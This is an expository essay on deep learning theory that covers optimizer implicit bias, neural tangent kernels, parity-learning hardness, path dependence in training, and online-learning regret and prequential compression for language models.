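Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so all weights move at about the same speed. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam reaches the maximum margin relative to the size of the largest weight.

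In practice, Adam adds a small constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, to the divisor. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the division no longer equalizes them, and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate that in full-batch training with a step size that shrinks like 1/√t, this change happens after a number of steps proportional to (ln(1/ε))², a factor of about 340 for the usual ε. By then the weights have nearly the maximum margin relative to the largest weight. They turn towards the Euclidean solution over a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, so a practical run may stop long before it reaches the solution that Adam approaches in theory. Fan and Szepesvári note that this late change of direction can improve or worsen predictions on new data.

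Batch size also affects which solution Adam finds. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean maximum margin. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, maximizes a type of margin that does not depend on batch size.

Muon, a recent optimizer for large language models, works on whole weight matrices. It keeps the gradient matrix's singular vectors but sets all its singular values to 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves that this leads to the maximum margin relative to the largest singular value of the weights. In practice, engineers approximate this step with five steps of a polynomial iteration and a stabilizing constant of 10⁻⁷. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that this version converges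 to the same direction as gradient descent if the steps are small enough. As with Adam, this happens because the update is nearly proportional to the gradient when the gradient is tiny compared with the constant. Without the constant, five steps can lead to a direction that is optimal by neither measure. These results again describe the limit, and the gradient has to fall far below 10⁻⁷ before they apply.

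Choosing an optimizer is thus a little like choosing a prior.

### Wide networks as linear models

The results about linear regression also apply to very wide networks. Near its starting weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately

f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f₀(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This is linear in θ. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that for small enough step sizes, the approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity. Each weight moves so little that the gradients ∇f₀(x) stay practically constant. The network then learns like a linear regression with ∇f₀(x) as its inputs. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product Θ(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x)·∇f₀(x′), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x.

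If only the last layer is trainable, sample-then-optimize applies, and each trained network is a posterior sample. If all layers train, Lee and colleagues show that the trained networks generally follow no model's posterior. With one training example x₁ and target y, training on squared error ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) − [Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁)]·(f₀(x₁) − y)

A posterior sample has the same form, but with the covariance of the random initial outputs in place of Θ. That covariance, as He and colleagues explain, equals only the last layer's share of Θ. The hidden layers contribute the rest through training, but the initial outputs lack the matching variance. He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding a fixed random function to each network, which makes the trained network a posterior sample for the prior with covariance Θ.

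We can calculate the size of the difference for the infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, using the earlier section's two images at 60 degrees to each other. The correlation between the images is 0.61 in the last layer's share of Θ and 0.33 in the hidden layer's share. The two shares are equally large, so the ratio in the formula is the average of these correlations, 0.47.

| What trains | Mean output on the test image | Variance | Chance of a positive output |
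|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (posterior) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 78% |
| All layers | 0.47 | 0.65 | 72% |
| All layers, with the added random function (posterior for Θ) | 0.47 | 1.56 | 65% |

Ordinary training is not far from the posterior of the random network here, although it does not sample from it.

Θ depends on the architecture, not the labels, so a network in this regime cannot learn which features of the input are useful. Lee and colleagues found that the linear model described some practical architectures well, but other researchers suspect that the regime is too simple for realistic networks. When the hidden weights change substantially, so does the implicit bias. In the two-neuron network above, if both neurons are active, the trained network relies almost entirely on x₂. Coordinate descent reaches the same solution in the table, while gradient descent on a plain linear classifier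 weights the two inputs 1 to 2. Training the network favors a small sum of absolute weights because each input's coefficient is a product of two trained weights.

### When the chosen fit is a good one

The minimum-norm solution is the posterior mean in the noise-free regression. If the true weights came from a standard Gaussian, no other rule would have a lower expected squared error. But it can be far off for particular true weights. If they are (5, 0), the correct prediction for the input (1, 0) is 5, but the minimum-norm solution predicts 1. Its prediction also depends on the units. Measuring the second input in units ten times as large changes x to (1, 0.2), and the prediction for (1, 0) becomes 4.8.

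Noise in the targets is a further problem because a perfect fit reproduces it. Suppose the target is one strong input of variance 1 plus noise of variance 1, and there are 100 training examples. The best linear predictor has a squared error of 1. Now suppose there are also D weak Gaussian inputs, unrelated to the target, with a total variance of 10. If D is at least 100, gradient descent from zero fits every noisy target exactly. The memorized noise adds roughly 100/(D − 101) to the squared error on new data.

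| Weak inputs | Added squared error from memorized noise |
|---|---|
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 110 weak inputs, the model needs large weights to fit the noise, and these ruin its predictions. With 10,000, it fits the noise with many small weights, whose effects on a new example nearly cancel. The strong input gets a coefficient of about 100/110, or 0.91, which adds roughly another 0.02 in error. The model fits the noise perfectly, yet its error is within about 3% of the best in its class. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* calls this benign overfitting and credits the phenomenon to Bartlett and colleagues (2020).

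Benign overfitting also explains how a posterior can predict well under a false assumption of no noise. Before training, the 10,000 weak inputs with random weights contribute a term that acts just like noise of variance 10. A model that assumes no noise therefore fits the strong input much as a model with noise would. This works only if the total variance of the weak inputs is not too large. If it were 1,000, the coefficient of the strong input would shrink to about 0.09, and the model would miss most of the signal.

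In classification, mislabeled examples can do more lasting damage, because the maximum-margin direction depends only on the support vectors, and a mislabeled example is likely to become one.

### Low log loss with many errors

If no linear classifier gets every label right, the lowest log loss may be at finite weights. The problem is still convex, so gradient descent with a suitable step size finds the linear classifier with the lowest log loss. That classifier can be a terrible one. Consider a single input x with the following distribution:

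| x | Label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 45% |
| −1 | − | 45% |
| 10 | − | 5% |
| −10 | + | 5% |

The classifier predicts + when wx + b is positive. With b = 0 and any positive w, it is wrong only on the two rare inputs, so its error rate is 10%, the lowest any linear classifier can reach. But at w = 1 it is extremely confident in its wrong predictions on those inputs, and its average log loss is 1.28 nats. At w = 0, where every predicted probability is 50%, the loss is 0.693. Moving w slightly above zero raises the loss, because the rare inputs are ten times as large as the common ones and together affect the loss more. The loss is lowest, at 0.6927, when w ≈ −0.018 and b = 0, but this classifier gets every common input wrong, so its error rate is 90%.

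More data do not help, because this classifier already minimizes log loss on the true distribution. Bayes' rule does not help either, because the posterior concentrates on the same classifier. Both methods minimize log loss here, but not the number of errors. Gradient descent cannot minimize the number of errors directly, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes that number, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

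A larger class removes the conflict. A network that can output + at 1 and − at 10 can fit all four inputs with no errors and a log loss near zero. More generally, if the class contains the true probabilities, they have the lowest log loss, and predicting the more probable label makes as few errors as any classifier can.

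## Parity functions: when training misses a predictor the network can represent

A larger class of predictors helps only if training can find the good ones in it. Parity functions are a standard test of this, because a small network can compute them exactly but gradient descent may fail to learn them.

The input is a string of n random bits, of which k are relevant. The label is "odd" if the relevant bits contain an odd number of 1s and "even" otherwise. The learner knows k but not which bits are relevant. If we write each 1 as −1 and each 0 as +1, the label is the product of the relevant bits.

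With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant bits, so identifying the right one takes about 14 bits of information. Any wrong set predicts the correct label for exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong sets left is 19,599/2²⁰, or about 0.02. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on the 19,600 sets will almost always have identified the right one by then.

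A network needs only three hidden ReLU neurons to represent the answer. Let s be the number of ones among the three relevant bits, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Then

f = 1 − 2r(s) + 4r(s − 1) − 4r(s − 2)

equals 1, −1, 1 and −1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, as required. The best-in-class predictor makes no errors, so if a trained network does badly, the fault lies with the training.

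### Why the gradient carries so little information

Someone who identifies only two of the three relevant bits still predicts correctly exactly half the time, no better than someone who has identified none. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) derive a limit on gradients from this observation in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*.

The loss here is the hinge loss, which equals 1 − yŷ as long as the network's output ŷ stays between −1 and 1. The derivative of the average loss with respect to a weight is minus the average of y·φ, where φ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. φ depends on the network and the input but not on which parity is the target, so the gradient depends on the target only through the correlation between y and φ.

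Different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of φ with all 19,600 parities add up to at most the average of φ². If φ stays between −1 and 1, the average squared correlation is at most 1/19,600, so a typical derivative is no larger than 1/140, or about 0.007.

The derivative on a single example can be as large as 1, so averaging over a batch of B examples leaves noise of up to about 1/√B. The batch would need around 20,000 examples to reduce the noise in one weight's derivative to the size of the signal. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are 17 trillion candidate sets. Fifty examples are still almost always enough to identify the right one, but the typical derivative is at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. A batch would need about 17 trillion examples to reduce the noise to that size.

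Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also prove that if a computer rounds gradients to multiples of a number much larger than their typical size, gradient descent never moves from its starting weights for most targets. Random noise in the gradients does not help within a limited number of steps, because the weights then follow the same random walk whatever the target is. Real computers can represent numbers much smaller than 10⁻⁷, so in practice sampling noise is the more serious obstacle.

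The same argument applies to every learner that works with averages. In a statistical query, the learner requests the average of some function of the input and label, and the answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. If τ is 0.1, at most 100 parities can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with any one query function, and zero is an acceptable answer for all the others. Each query therefore rules out at most 100 of the 19,600 candidates, so the learner needs at least 195 queries. For n = 100 and k = 10, it needs more than 170 billion.

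Learners that look at individual examples can avoid this limit. Each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2 about which bits are relevant, so Gaussian elimination finds the answer from little more than n examples. But this method fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. Most researchers believe that with noisy labels, every algorithm, not just SGD, needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

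### Training networks on parities

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks on problems with 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, using a fresh batch at every step. They tried fifteen configurations with three loss functions, three distributions of initial weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs.

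The number of steps grew roughly like n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the statistical-query limit. For larger n the exponent got worse. (According to *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), a version of SGD that uses only the signs of the gradients matches the limit.)

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Several of the results contradict the idea that training is a random search, though the sudden drop looks like one succeeding. A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but none of a million training runs did. If it were a random search, making the network wider would be like running more searches in parallel, but beyond a certain width there was no further speedup. Repeated runs from the same initial weights also took similar numbers of steps, even though they saw different batches.

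Barak and colleagues trace the progress to small differences in the average gradient. For a ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1, with n = 51, k = 4 and loss −yŷ, the derivative for bit i is minus the average of y·xᵢ, counting only inputs whose bits have a positive sum. If bit i is relevant, y·xᵢ is the product of the other three relevant bits; otherwise it is a product of five bits. Whether the sum is positive correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the derivative is 0.00115 in size for the relevant bits and 0.00007 for the rest. Over many steps, this small difference separates the relevant weights from the others.

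A simpler network shows why the error hardly changes in the meantime. Its input has three blocks of 1,000 bits, with one relevant bit in each. The network computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the three sums. If all weights start at 1, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. The three relevant weights stay equal, so their shared value v follows dv/dt = v². The solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

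| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weights | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 49.2% |
| 95% | 20 | 44.7% |
| 98% | 50 | 15% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.2% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weights have doubled, but their effect is still small compared with the combined effect of the 999 irrelevant bits in each block. Barak and colleagues found similar hidden progress in ordinary networks. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the error stayed flat, and this measure behaved differently when they trained a network on pure noise.

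This kind of learning requires the hidden weights to change. Barak and colleagues prove that a linear model on fixed features, such as the neural tangent kernel of a narrow network, can't fit all sparse parities unless it has a huge number of features or very large weights.

These experiments also distinguish SGD from sampling random networks until one fits. With standard initial weights, the probability that a random network comes close to a given sparse parity shrinks exponentially with n, so SGD is far faster than such sampling when k is small.

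For large k, Bayesian sampling and SGD give different results. With n = 100 and k = 10, ten hidden neurons with about 1,000 weights can represent the target. Suppose each weight has to fall in a range with a prior probability of 1%. The prior probability of fitting the data is then at least 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and the PAC-Bayes bound for perfect fits guarantees at most 10% error after roughly 44,000 examples. A network drawn from the posterior would therefore predict well, but the same network trained with SGD would probably still do no better than chance on new inputs after any realistic amount of training time.

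### A network designed to be trained

With a suitable network and initial weights, SGD can in principle learn parities. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that for any learning problem that some efficient algorithm can solve, there is a network of moderate size, with specially chosen initial weights, that SGD trains to practically the same accuracy. The initial weights do not depend on the particular target, and the result tolerates some noise in the gradients.

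The proof relies on batches of one example. The gradient from a single example depends on that example's individual bits, so a suitably wired network can store those bits in its weights and run an algorithm on them. Averaging over a large batch destroys this information. Abbe and Sandon prove that noisy gradient descent with large batches cannot efficiently learn parities whose k grows with n, whatever the architecture or initial weights.

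*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) gives a more general condition, which depends on the relationship between the batch size and the precision of the gradients. If the gradients are precise enough, even full-batch gradient descent can match any learner that uses examples directly.

Standard training starts from random weights, with no hidden program for Gaussian elimination in the network, so these results don't describe it. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to replace a general learning algorithm with SGD in this way. Their theorem still shows that an impossibility result for SGD has to assume something about the initial weights, the batch size or the noise. They conjecture that randomly initialized networks fail to learn a target whenever it has almost no correlation with the functions such networks compute.

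### How close gradient descent gets to the best neuron

In the parity problem, OPT, the loss of the best predictor in the class, is zero. A best-in-class guarantee is harder to achieve when even the best predictor makes errors. *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) studies this case for the smallest possible network, a single neuron that predicts σ(w·x). Inputs and labels can have any relationship, as long as both are bounded. The loss is half the mean squared error, and OPT is the lowest loss of any neuron whose weight vector has length at most 1.

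If σ is strictly increasing, they prove that gradient descent from zero finds weights with

loss ≤ C·OPT + a term proportional to 1/√m

where m is the number of training examples and C = 12(L/γ)³ + 2. L is the steepest slope of σ, and γ is its lowest slope over the range of inputs that matters. An agnostic learner would have to reach OPT + ε, so the guarantee falls short by the factor C.

This factor, C, can be large. For a sigmoid neuron, which outputs 1/(1 + e^−z), with inputs of length at most 1, L is 0.25, γ is 0.105 and C is about 164. With all weights at zero, the neuron always outputs ½, so its loss is at most 0.125 if the labels lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee improves on this only if OPT is below about 0.0008. Gradient descent may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

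For a ReLU neuron, the bound is proportional to the square root of OPT and also requires the inputs to be sufficiently spread out. If OPT is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01. Frei and colleagues are unsure whether the square root reflects a weakness of gradient descent or only of their proof.

Part of the factor comes from misspecification. A prediction's error is the sum of the difference between the prediction and the best neuron's output and the difference between that output and the label. If the label is the best neuron's output plus noise with mean zero, the product of these two differences averages to zero, and the loss is exactly OPT plus the loss from the first difference. With arbitrary labels, the product can have a positive average, and bounding the loss with the general inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² already doubles the OPT term.

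When the noise has mean zero, Frei and colleagues prove the full guarantee of OPT + ε for both kinds of neuron. The size of the noise may depend on the input, as in the linear regression where Bayesian averaging did badly. Gradient descent on squared error therefore has a best-in-class guarantee when the class can represent the average label for each input, even if the assumed noise model is wrong.

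For arbitrary labels, there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can reach OPT + ε with a ReLU neuron. Frei and colleagues cite a proof by Goel and colleagues that doing so is as hard as learning sparse parities with noise, even for Gaussian inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues improved the ReLU guarantee to a constant times OPT by running gradient descent on a different, convex loss. They also got within a factor of 1 + δ of OPT, for any δ above zero, with a learner that may return something other than a single neuron.

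Misspecification can make an easy problem hard. A function is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Monotone functions of k bits are easy to learn if the labels are correct, because a learner can find the relevant bits one by one. For example, if the label is the majority vote of three unknown bits, each of those bits agrees with the label 75% of the time.

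In *Approximate resilience, monotonicity, and the complexity of agnostic learning*, Dachman-Soled, Feldman and colleagues (2014) keep the class of monotone functions but let the labels only resemble a monotone function. They prove that some monotone functions agree closely with functions that have no correlation with any parity of a few bits. If the labels come from one of these uncorrelated functions, a monotone function still predicts nearly all of them, so OPT is small, but simple statistics don't help identify which one. A statistical-query learner then needs time of order n to a power that grows almost like √k just to do noticeably better than guessing.

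### Whether the course of training matters

In the parity experiments, some runs solved the problem and others with the same settings did not. Hebbar and Hubinger call the general issue path dependence, which they define in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training.

If path dependence is low, different runs end with much the same model, and the order in which the network learns things does not matter. Researchers could then describe training by a prior and an update, as the Bayesian theories do. Laboratories with slightly different methods would get similar models. But checking the model's mechanisms halfway through training might be worthless, because later training could replace them.

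If path dependence is high, what the network learns first determines what it learns later. Early checks and interventions would then be more useful, and laboratories would have to copy each other's methods closely to get the same result. To predict which of two solutions training will find, you would have to work through the stages of learning, not just compare how simple the solutions are.

Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which description is right. They also point out that consistency between runs and consistency over time are separate questions. In the parity experiments, for example, successful runs all compute the same function, yet halfway through training the weights already show which function it will be, while the loss shows almost nothing.

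Whether repeated training runs reach the same function depends on the task. Nearly all of Mingard and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST runs did. Successful runs on parities also reach the same function whatever path training takes, but the path does affect whether a run succeeds within a fixed number of steps. Barak and colleagues found that success within that limit depends mostly on the initial weights. Some networks with only k hidden neurons, the minimum for representing the target, never learned it. One such run could learn the parity while another's accuracy showed no sign of learning.

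Readers of Hebbar and Hubinger's post offered evidence on both sides. One reported that language models of many sizes form induction heads (components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) at about the same point in training. Others said that reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds often end very differently.

Another reader described training a network with 500 neurons per layer on a toy classification task. The network was trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, then without the penalty. This gave a decision boundary that ordinary training did not produce, and it lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. The result shows that an early intervention can have lasting effects, but not that ordinary runs differ from each other. Even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same result, a deliberate change to the training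 could still lead to a different one. The experiment does not refute posterior sampling, because that is a claim about the random starts.

### Simple functions that are hard to find

Parities are a better objection to the Bayesian picture, because they are simple. "Multiply bits 4, 17 and 38" is a short description, and a prior based on description length gives it a high probability. But gradient descent makes small changes, and no sequence of small improvements in the predictions leads to the parity. Evolution has a similar limitation. The wheel is a simple idea, but half a wheel is of little use to an animal, and wheels are very rare in nature.

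The objection counts against using simplicity alone to predict what SGD will learn, because SGD also has to be able to reach a function through intermediate stages that lower the loss. It does not refute every Bayesian account, since a network's own prior may differ from one based on description length.

Suppose the training data also include labels for the first relevant bit alone, then for the parity of the first two, and so on up to ten. Each stage adds one bit to a parity the network has already learned, so with n = 100 there are at most 100 candidates per stage, instead of 17 trillion possible sets of ten bits. Such stages may be common in practice.

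Barak and colleagues note that networks can also learn parities efficiently under various assumptions about the inputs. For instance, if each bit is zero 90% of the time, the label is no longer independent of the individual relevant bits. With k = 10, the label's covariance with each relevant bit is 0.8⁹ − 0.8¹¹, or about 0.05, and its covariance with each irrelevant bit is zero. Ten thousand examples are then enough to identify the relevant bits one at a time.

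## One-pass language model training as online prediction

Barak and colleagues trained their parity networks on a fresh batch at every step, so the networks predicted the labels before learning from them. Language models usually train on most of their text this way too. The training program measures the loss on a batch with the current weights before using the batch to update them. If no text repeats, the training loss on each batch also measures how well the model predicts unseen text.

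We can add up these losses over the whole run and compare the sum with a fixed predictor's total. The first section's regret bound for the Bayesian average applies to such totals, and gradient descent has regret bounds too.

### Training loss as the length of a message

The total loss also has a meaning in data compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a large text in as few bits as possible, and both have the same training program and random seed.

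1. Alice's untrained network gives a probability to every possible first batch, and she uses these probabilities to encode the actual one.
2. Bob's network gives the same probabilities, so he can decode the batch.
3. Both train on the batch and end up with identical new weights.
4. They do the same with the next batch, until Bob has the whole text.

Alice encodes the text with arithmetic coding, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each possible text, with lengths equal to the texts' probabilities. She sends the binary digits of a number inside her text's piece, which takes about log₂(1/p) bits for a text of probability p. The length of her message is therefore about the sum of the training losses in bits. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) credit the statistician Dawid with this scheme, known as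 prequential (predictive sequential) coding.

Alice never sends the weights, so the model adds at most the length of its source code and supporting libraries to the message, according to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024). In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used this method to encode the 60,000 MNIST training labels in 4,100 bits. Sending the labels without a model takes about 199,000 bits, and sending a network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million.

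In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) instead used models that had already finished training to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia. The table shows the compressed size as a share of the original, first excluding and then including the size of the compressor. Chinchilla is a language model with 70 billion weights.

| Compressor | Compressed text only | Text plus program or weights |
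|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard compression program | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the text. It saves 0.24 bytes per byte of text compared with gzip, so it would have to compress about 580 gigabytes of similar text to save as many bytes as its weights take up.

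Neither column measures how many bits learning adds to the code. The 8.3% excludes the weights, and the 14,008.3% includes every bit used to store them, whether or not it helps prediction. A prequential code would count the bits added by learning, because it includes the high losses from early in training. Delétang and colleagues did not compute this code's length because the sender and receiver would both have to train the model.

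### The regret of gradient descent on convex losses

Let ℓₜ(w) be the loss of weights w on example t, wₜ the weights before that example, and gₜ the gradient there. Online gradient descent sets wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ, which is SGD with batches of one. A convex loss lies above all its tangents, so for any fixed weights u:

ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ gₜ·(wₜ − u)

Each step changes the squared distance to u as follows:

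‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − u) + η²‖gₜ‖²

If the learner does much worse than u on an example, the middle term is large and the step moves the weights closer to u. This can't happen too often, because a distance can't fall below zero. Let D be the starting distance from u and G the greatest length of any gradient. Adding up T steps gives

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

With η = D/(G√T), the right side is DG√T, so the average regret per example shrinks like 1/√T. Like the Bayesian bound, this one holds for any sequence of examples. Some losses allow regret to grow more slowly than √T, and Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) has a chapter on them.

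For a Bayesian average over d smooth parameters, the regret is typically about (d/2) ln T plus a constant. T examples determine each parameter to a precision of about 1/√T, so the settings that predict almost as well as the best one have a prior weight of order T^(−d/2). Substituting this weight into the ln(1/prior weight) from the first section gives the (d/2) ln T.

The class of all coins, which has a single parameter θ, shows the difference. Log loss is convex in θ, and its gradient never exceeds 1 in size. If gradient descent starts at θ = 0 and we compare it with the coin that gives heads a probability of 0.8 (θ = 1.39), the bound on its regret after a million flips is about 1,390 nats. The Bayesian's regret is about 7 nats. Gradient descent may do far better than its bound. The bound also does not contain d, which helps when there are many parameters.

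Part of the Bayesian's advantage comes from averaging over hypotheses, especially when the model is wrong. Grünwald and de Rooij's *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* studies learners that always predict with the single best-fitting hypothesis so far. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, but the data have variance s². After i observations, the learner uses their average as its estimate of the mean, and this estimate has variance s²/i. Its expected loss on the next observation is s²/(2i) nats higher than if it used the true mean, so the total excess loss over T observations grows like (s²/2) ln T.

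A Bayesian with a flat prior uses the same average but a slightly larger variance, 1 + 1/i. Its extra expected loss is ½ ln(1 + 1/i), whatever s² is, and the total grows like ½ ln T. If the data have variance 4, the single-hypothesis learner's regret after a million observations is about 28 nats, compared with 7 for the Bayesian. The Bayesian's wider forecast is not in the class, so a learner restricted to the class cannot make it. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) describes modified single-estimate methods that do as well as Bayes even if the model is wrong.

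### From low regret to a good predictor

Online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound into a guarantee for new data when the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Since wₜ depends only on earlier examples, its expected loss on example t equals its true loss, which is its expected loss on a new example. The average true loss of w₁, …, w_T is therefore, in expectation, at most the true loss of u plus the regret divided by T.

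To get a single predictor, we can average the weights themselves. For a convex loss, the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) states the result in this form:

expected loss of the averaged weights ≤ expected loss of u + regret/T

With D = 10 and G = 1, averaged gradient descent reaches a loss within 0.05 nats of that of the best weights after (10/0.05)² = 40,000 examples. When the loss is convex, one pass of SGD therefore finds nearly the best predictor in its class, without any prior or posterior. *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019) gives a variant that computes each gradient at the running average of the weights, so the guarantee covers the points where the gradients are computed.

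### Where the proof breaks for networks

Suppose a network with two weights, u and v, outputs uv and has a target of 1, with the loss ½(uv − 1)². At u = v = 0 the gradient is zero and the loss is ½, while at u = v = 1 the loss is zero. The tangent inequality fails here because it would require ½ ≤ 0. Gradient descent that starts at zero never moves, so its regret after T steps is T/2 and its average regret stays at ½.

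Averaging weights fails too. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are perfect, but their average is (0, 0).

Picking one of the T weight settings at random avoids the averaging problem. The expected loss of that setting equals the average online loss, whether or not the loss is convex. For independent data, a language model's training losses therefore measure how well its checkpoints predict new text, on average over the run. But we no longer have a proof that these losses are close to those of the best weights.

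*Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion* (Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona, 2023) applies online learning to the updates instead of the weights. At each step, an online learner chooses an update Δₜ of length at most R. The algorithm moves the weights by Δₜ and computes a gradient gₜ at a random point on the line between the old and new weights. The average of gₜ·Δₜ over that random point is exactly the change in the loss. Because gₜ·Δₜ is linear in Δₜ, the convex theory applies to the choice of updates even when the network's loss is neither convex nor smooth.

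Compare the learner over K steps with someone who repeats one fixed update of length R, pointing against the sum of the gradients. By the earlier bound, the learner's regret against this update is at most RG√K. Rearranging gives, in expectation,

‖average gradient‖ ≤ (fall in loss)/(RK) + G/√K

The loss can't fall forever, so a long run must include stretches of K steps in which the gradients nearly cancel out. This guarantees that training comes near a stationary point, but not that the loss there is low. For example, the point (0, 0) in the small network is stationary. A network that guesses at random on the hardest parity problem of the previous section is also stationary for practical purposes, because its gradient is almost zero.

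*Understanding Adam Optimizer via Online Learning of Updates* (Ahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approach to explain the design of Adam. Follow-the-Regularized-Leader is an online method that chooses the update Δ that minimizes the total score on all past gradients plus a penalty for length. If the penalty is ‖Δ‖²/(2η), this update is −η times the sum of past gradients. Adam uses a similar sum but gives older gradients less weight, and divides the sum by a running measure of the gradients' size. Ahn and colleagues show that this corresponds to Follow-the-Regularized-Leader. The result helps explain why Adam's parts are useful, but it does not bound the distance to the best-in-class predictor.

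### Reading regret from a learning curve

Without a theorem about the best weights, we can still measure regret against the model at the end of training. The loss of a language model often falls roughly like a power law:

L(t) = E + A·t^(−α)

Here t is the number of examples or tokens so far, and E is the level that the curve approaches. The regret against the final model is the area under the curve and above its final value:

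∫₀ᵀ [A·t^(−α) − A·T^(−α)] dt = A·T^(1−α)·α/(1 − α)

For A = 10, α = 0.5 and T = 1,000,000, this is 10,000 nats, or 0.01 nats per example. That looks like good evidence of successful online learning, but the answer depends entirely on the comparison:

| Comparison predictor | Its average loss | Regret of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| The final model | E + 0.01 | 10,000 nats |
| A predictor at the limit of the curve | E | 20,000 nats |
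| Better weights that training never found, if they exist | E − 0.1 | 120,000 nats |

Nobody knows a large network's regret against its best weights, because nobody knows the loss of those weights. For example, a network that guesses at random throughout training on a parity problem has a loss of 0.693 nats per example. After a million examples, its regret is zero against the final model but 693,000 nats against the weights that compute the parity.

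Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, derive the same formula but use the area to estimate how much information the final model has absorbed. They reason that the whole prequential message lets Bob reconstruct both the data and the model, so subtracting the code length of the data under the final model leaves the code length of the model. They treat a large area as a good sign, because the area is small both for random data, where the loss can't fall, and for a simple pattern, where it falls almost at once. They call the estimate heuristic, and it was typically several times larger than one from a more rigorous code.

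Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tested whether regret against the final model predicts the generalization gap, the difference between performance on new data and on training data. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each in 40 stages on increasingly large parts of its training set. The correlation between regret and the gap was 0.92. This is partly expected, because regret is the loss of earlier models on examples they had not yet been trained on, minus the final model's training loss, and so already contains a kind of generalization gap.

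Yang and colleagues also derive an error bound from the regret, but as stated it is empty. For a network with no training errors, m training examples and n test examples, the bound allows b test errors whenever

C(n, b)/C(m+n, b) ≥ [δ/2 · 2^(−2·regret/δ)]/C(m+n, m)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. At b = n, the left side is 1/C(m+n, m), so the condition always holds. The bound therefore never rules out an error on every test example.

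### Fresh data and repeated data

All of this assumes that each example is new, but image classifiers usually train on the same images many times. To test how much difference that makes, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, generated about six million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. They trained two copies of each network for the same number of steps, one on the same 50,000 images 100 times and the other on five million different images once.

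The comparison used soft error, which is one minus the probability that a network gives to the correct label. On new images, the two copies had similar soft errors until the first copy made almost no errors on its training images. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the difference was often within 3%, although one copy had seen 100 times as many images.

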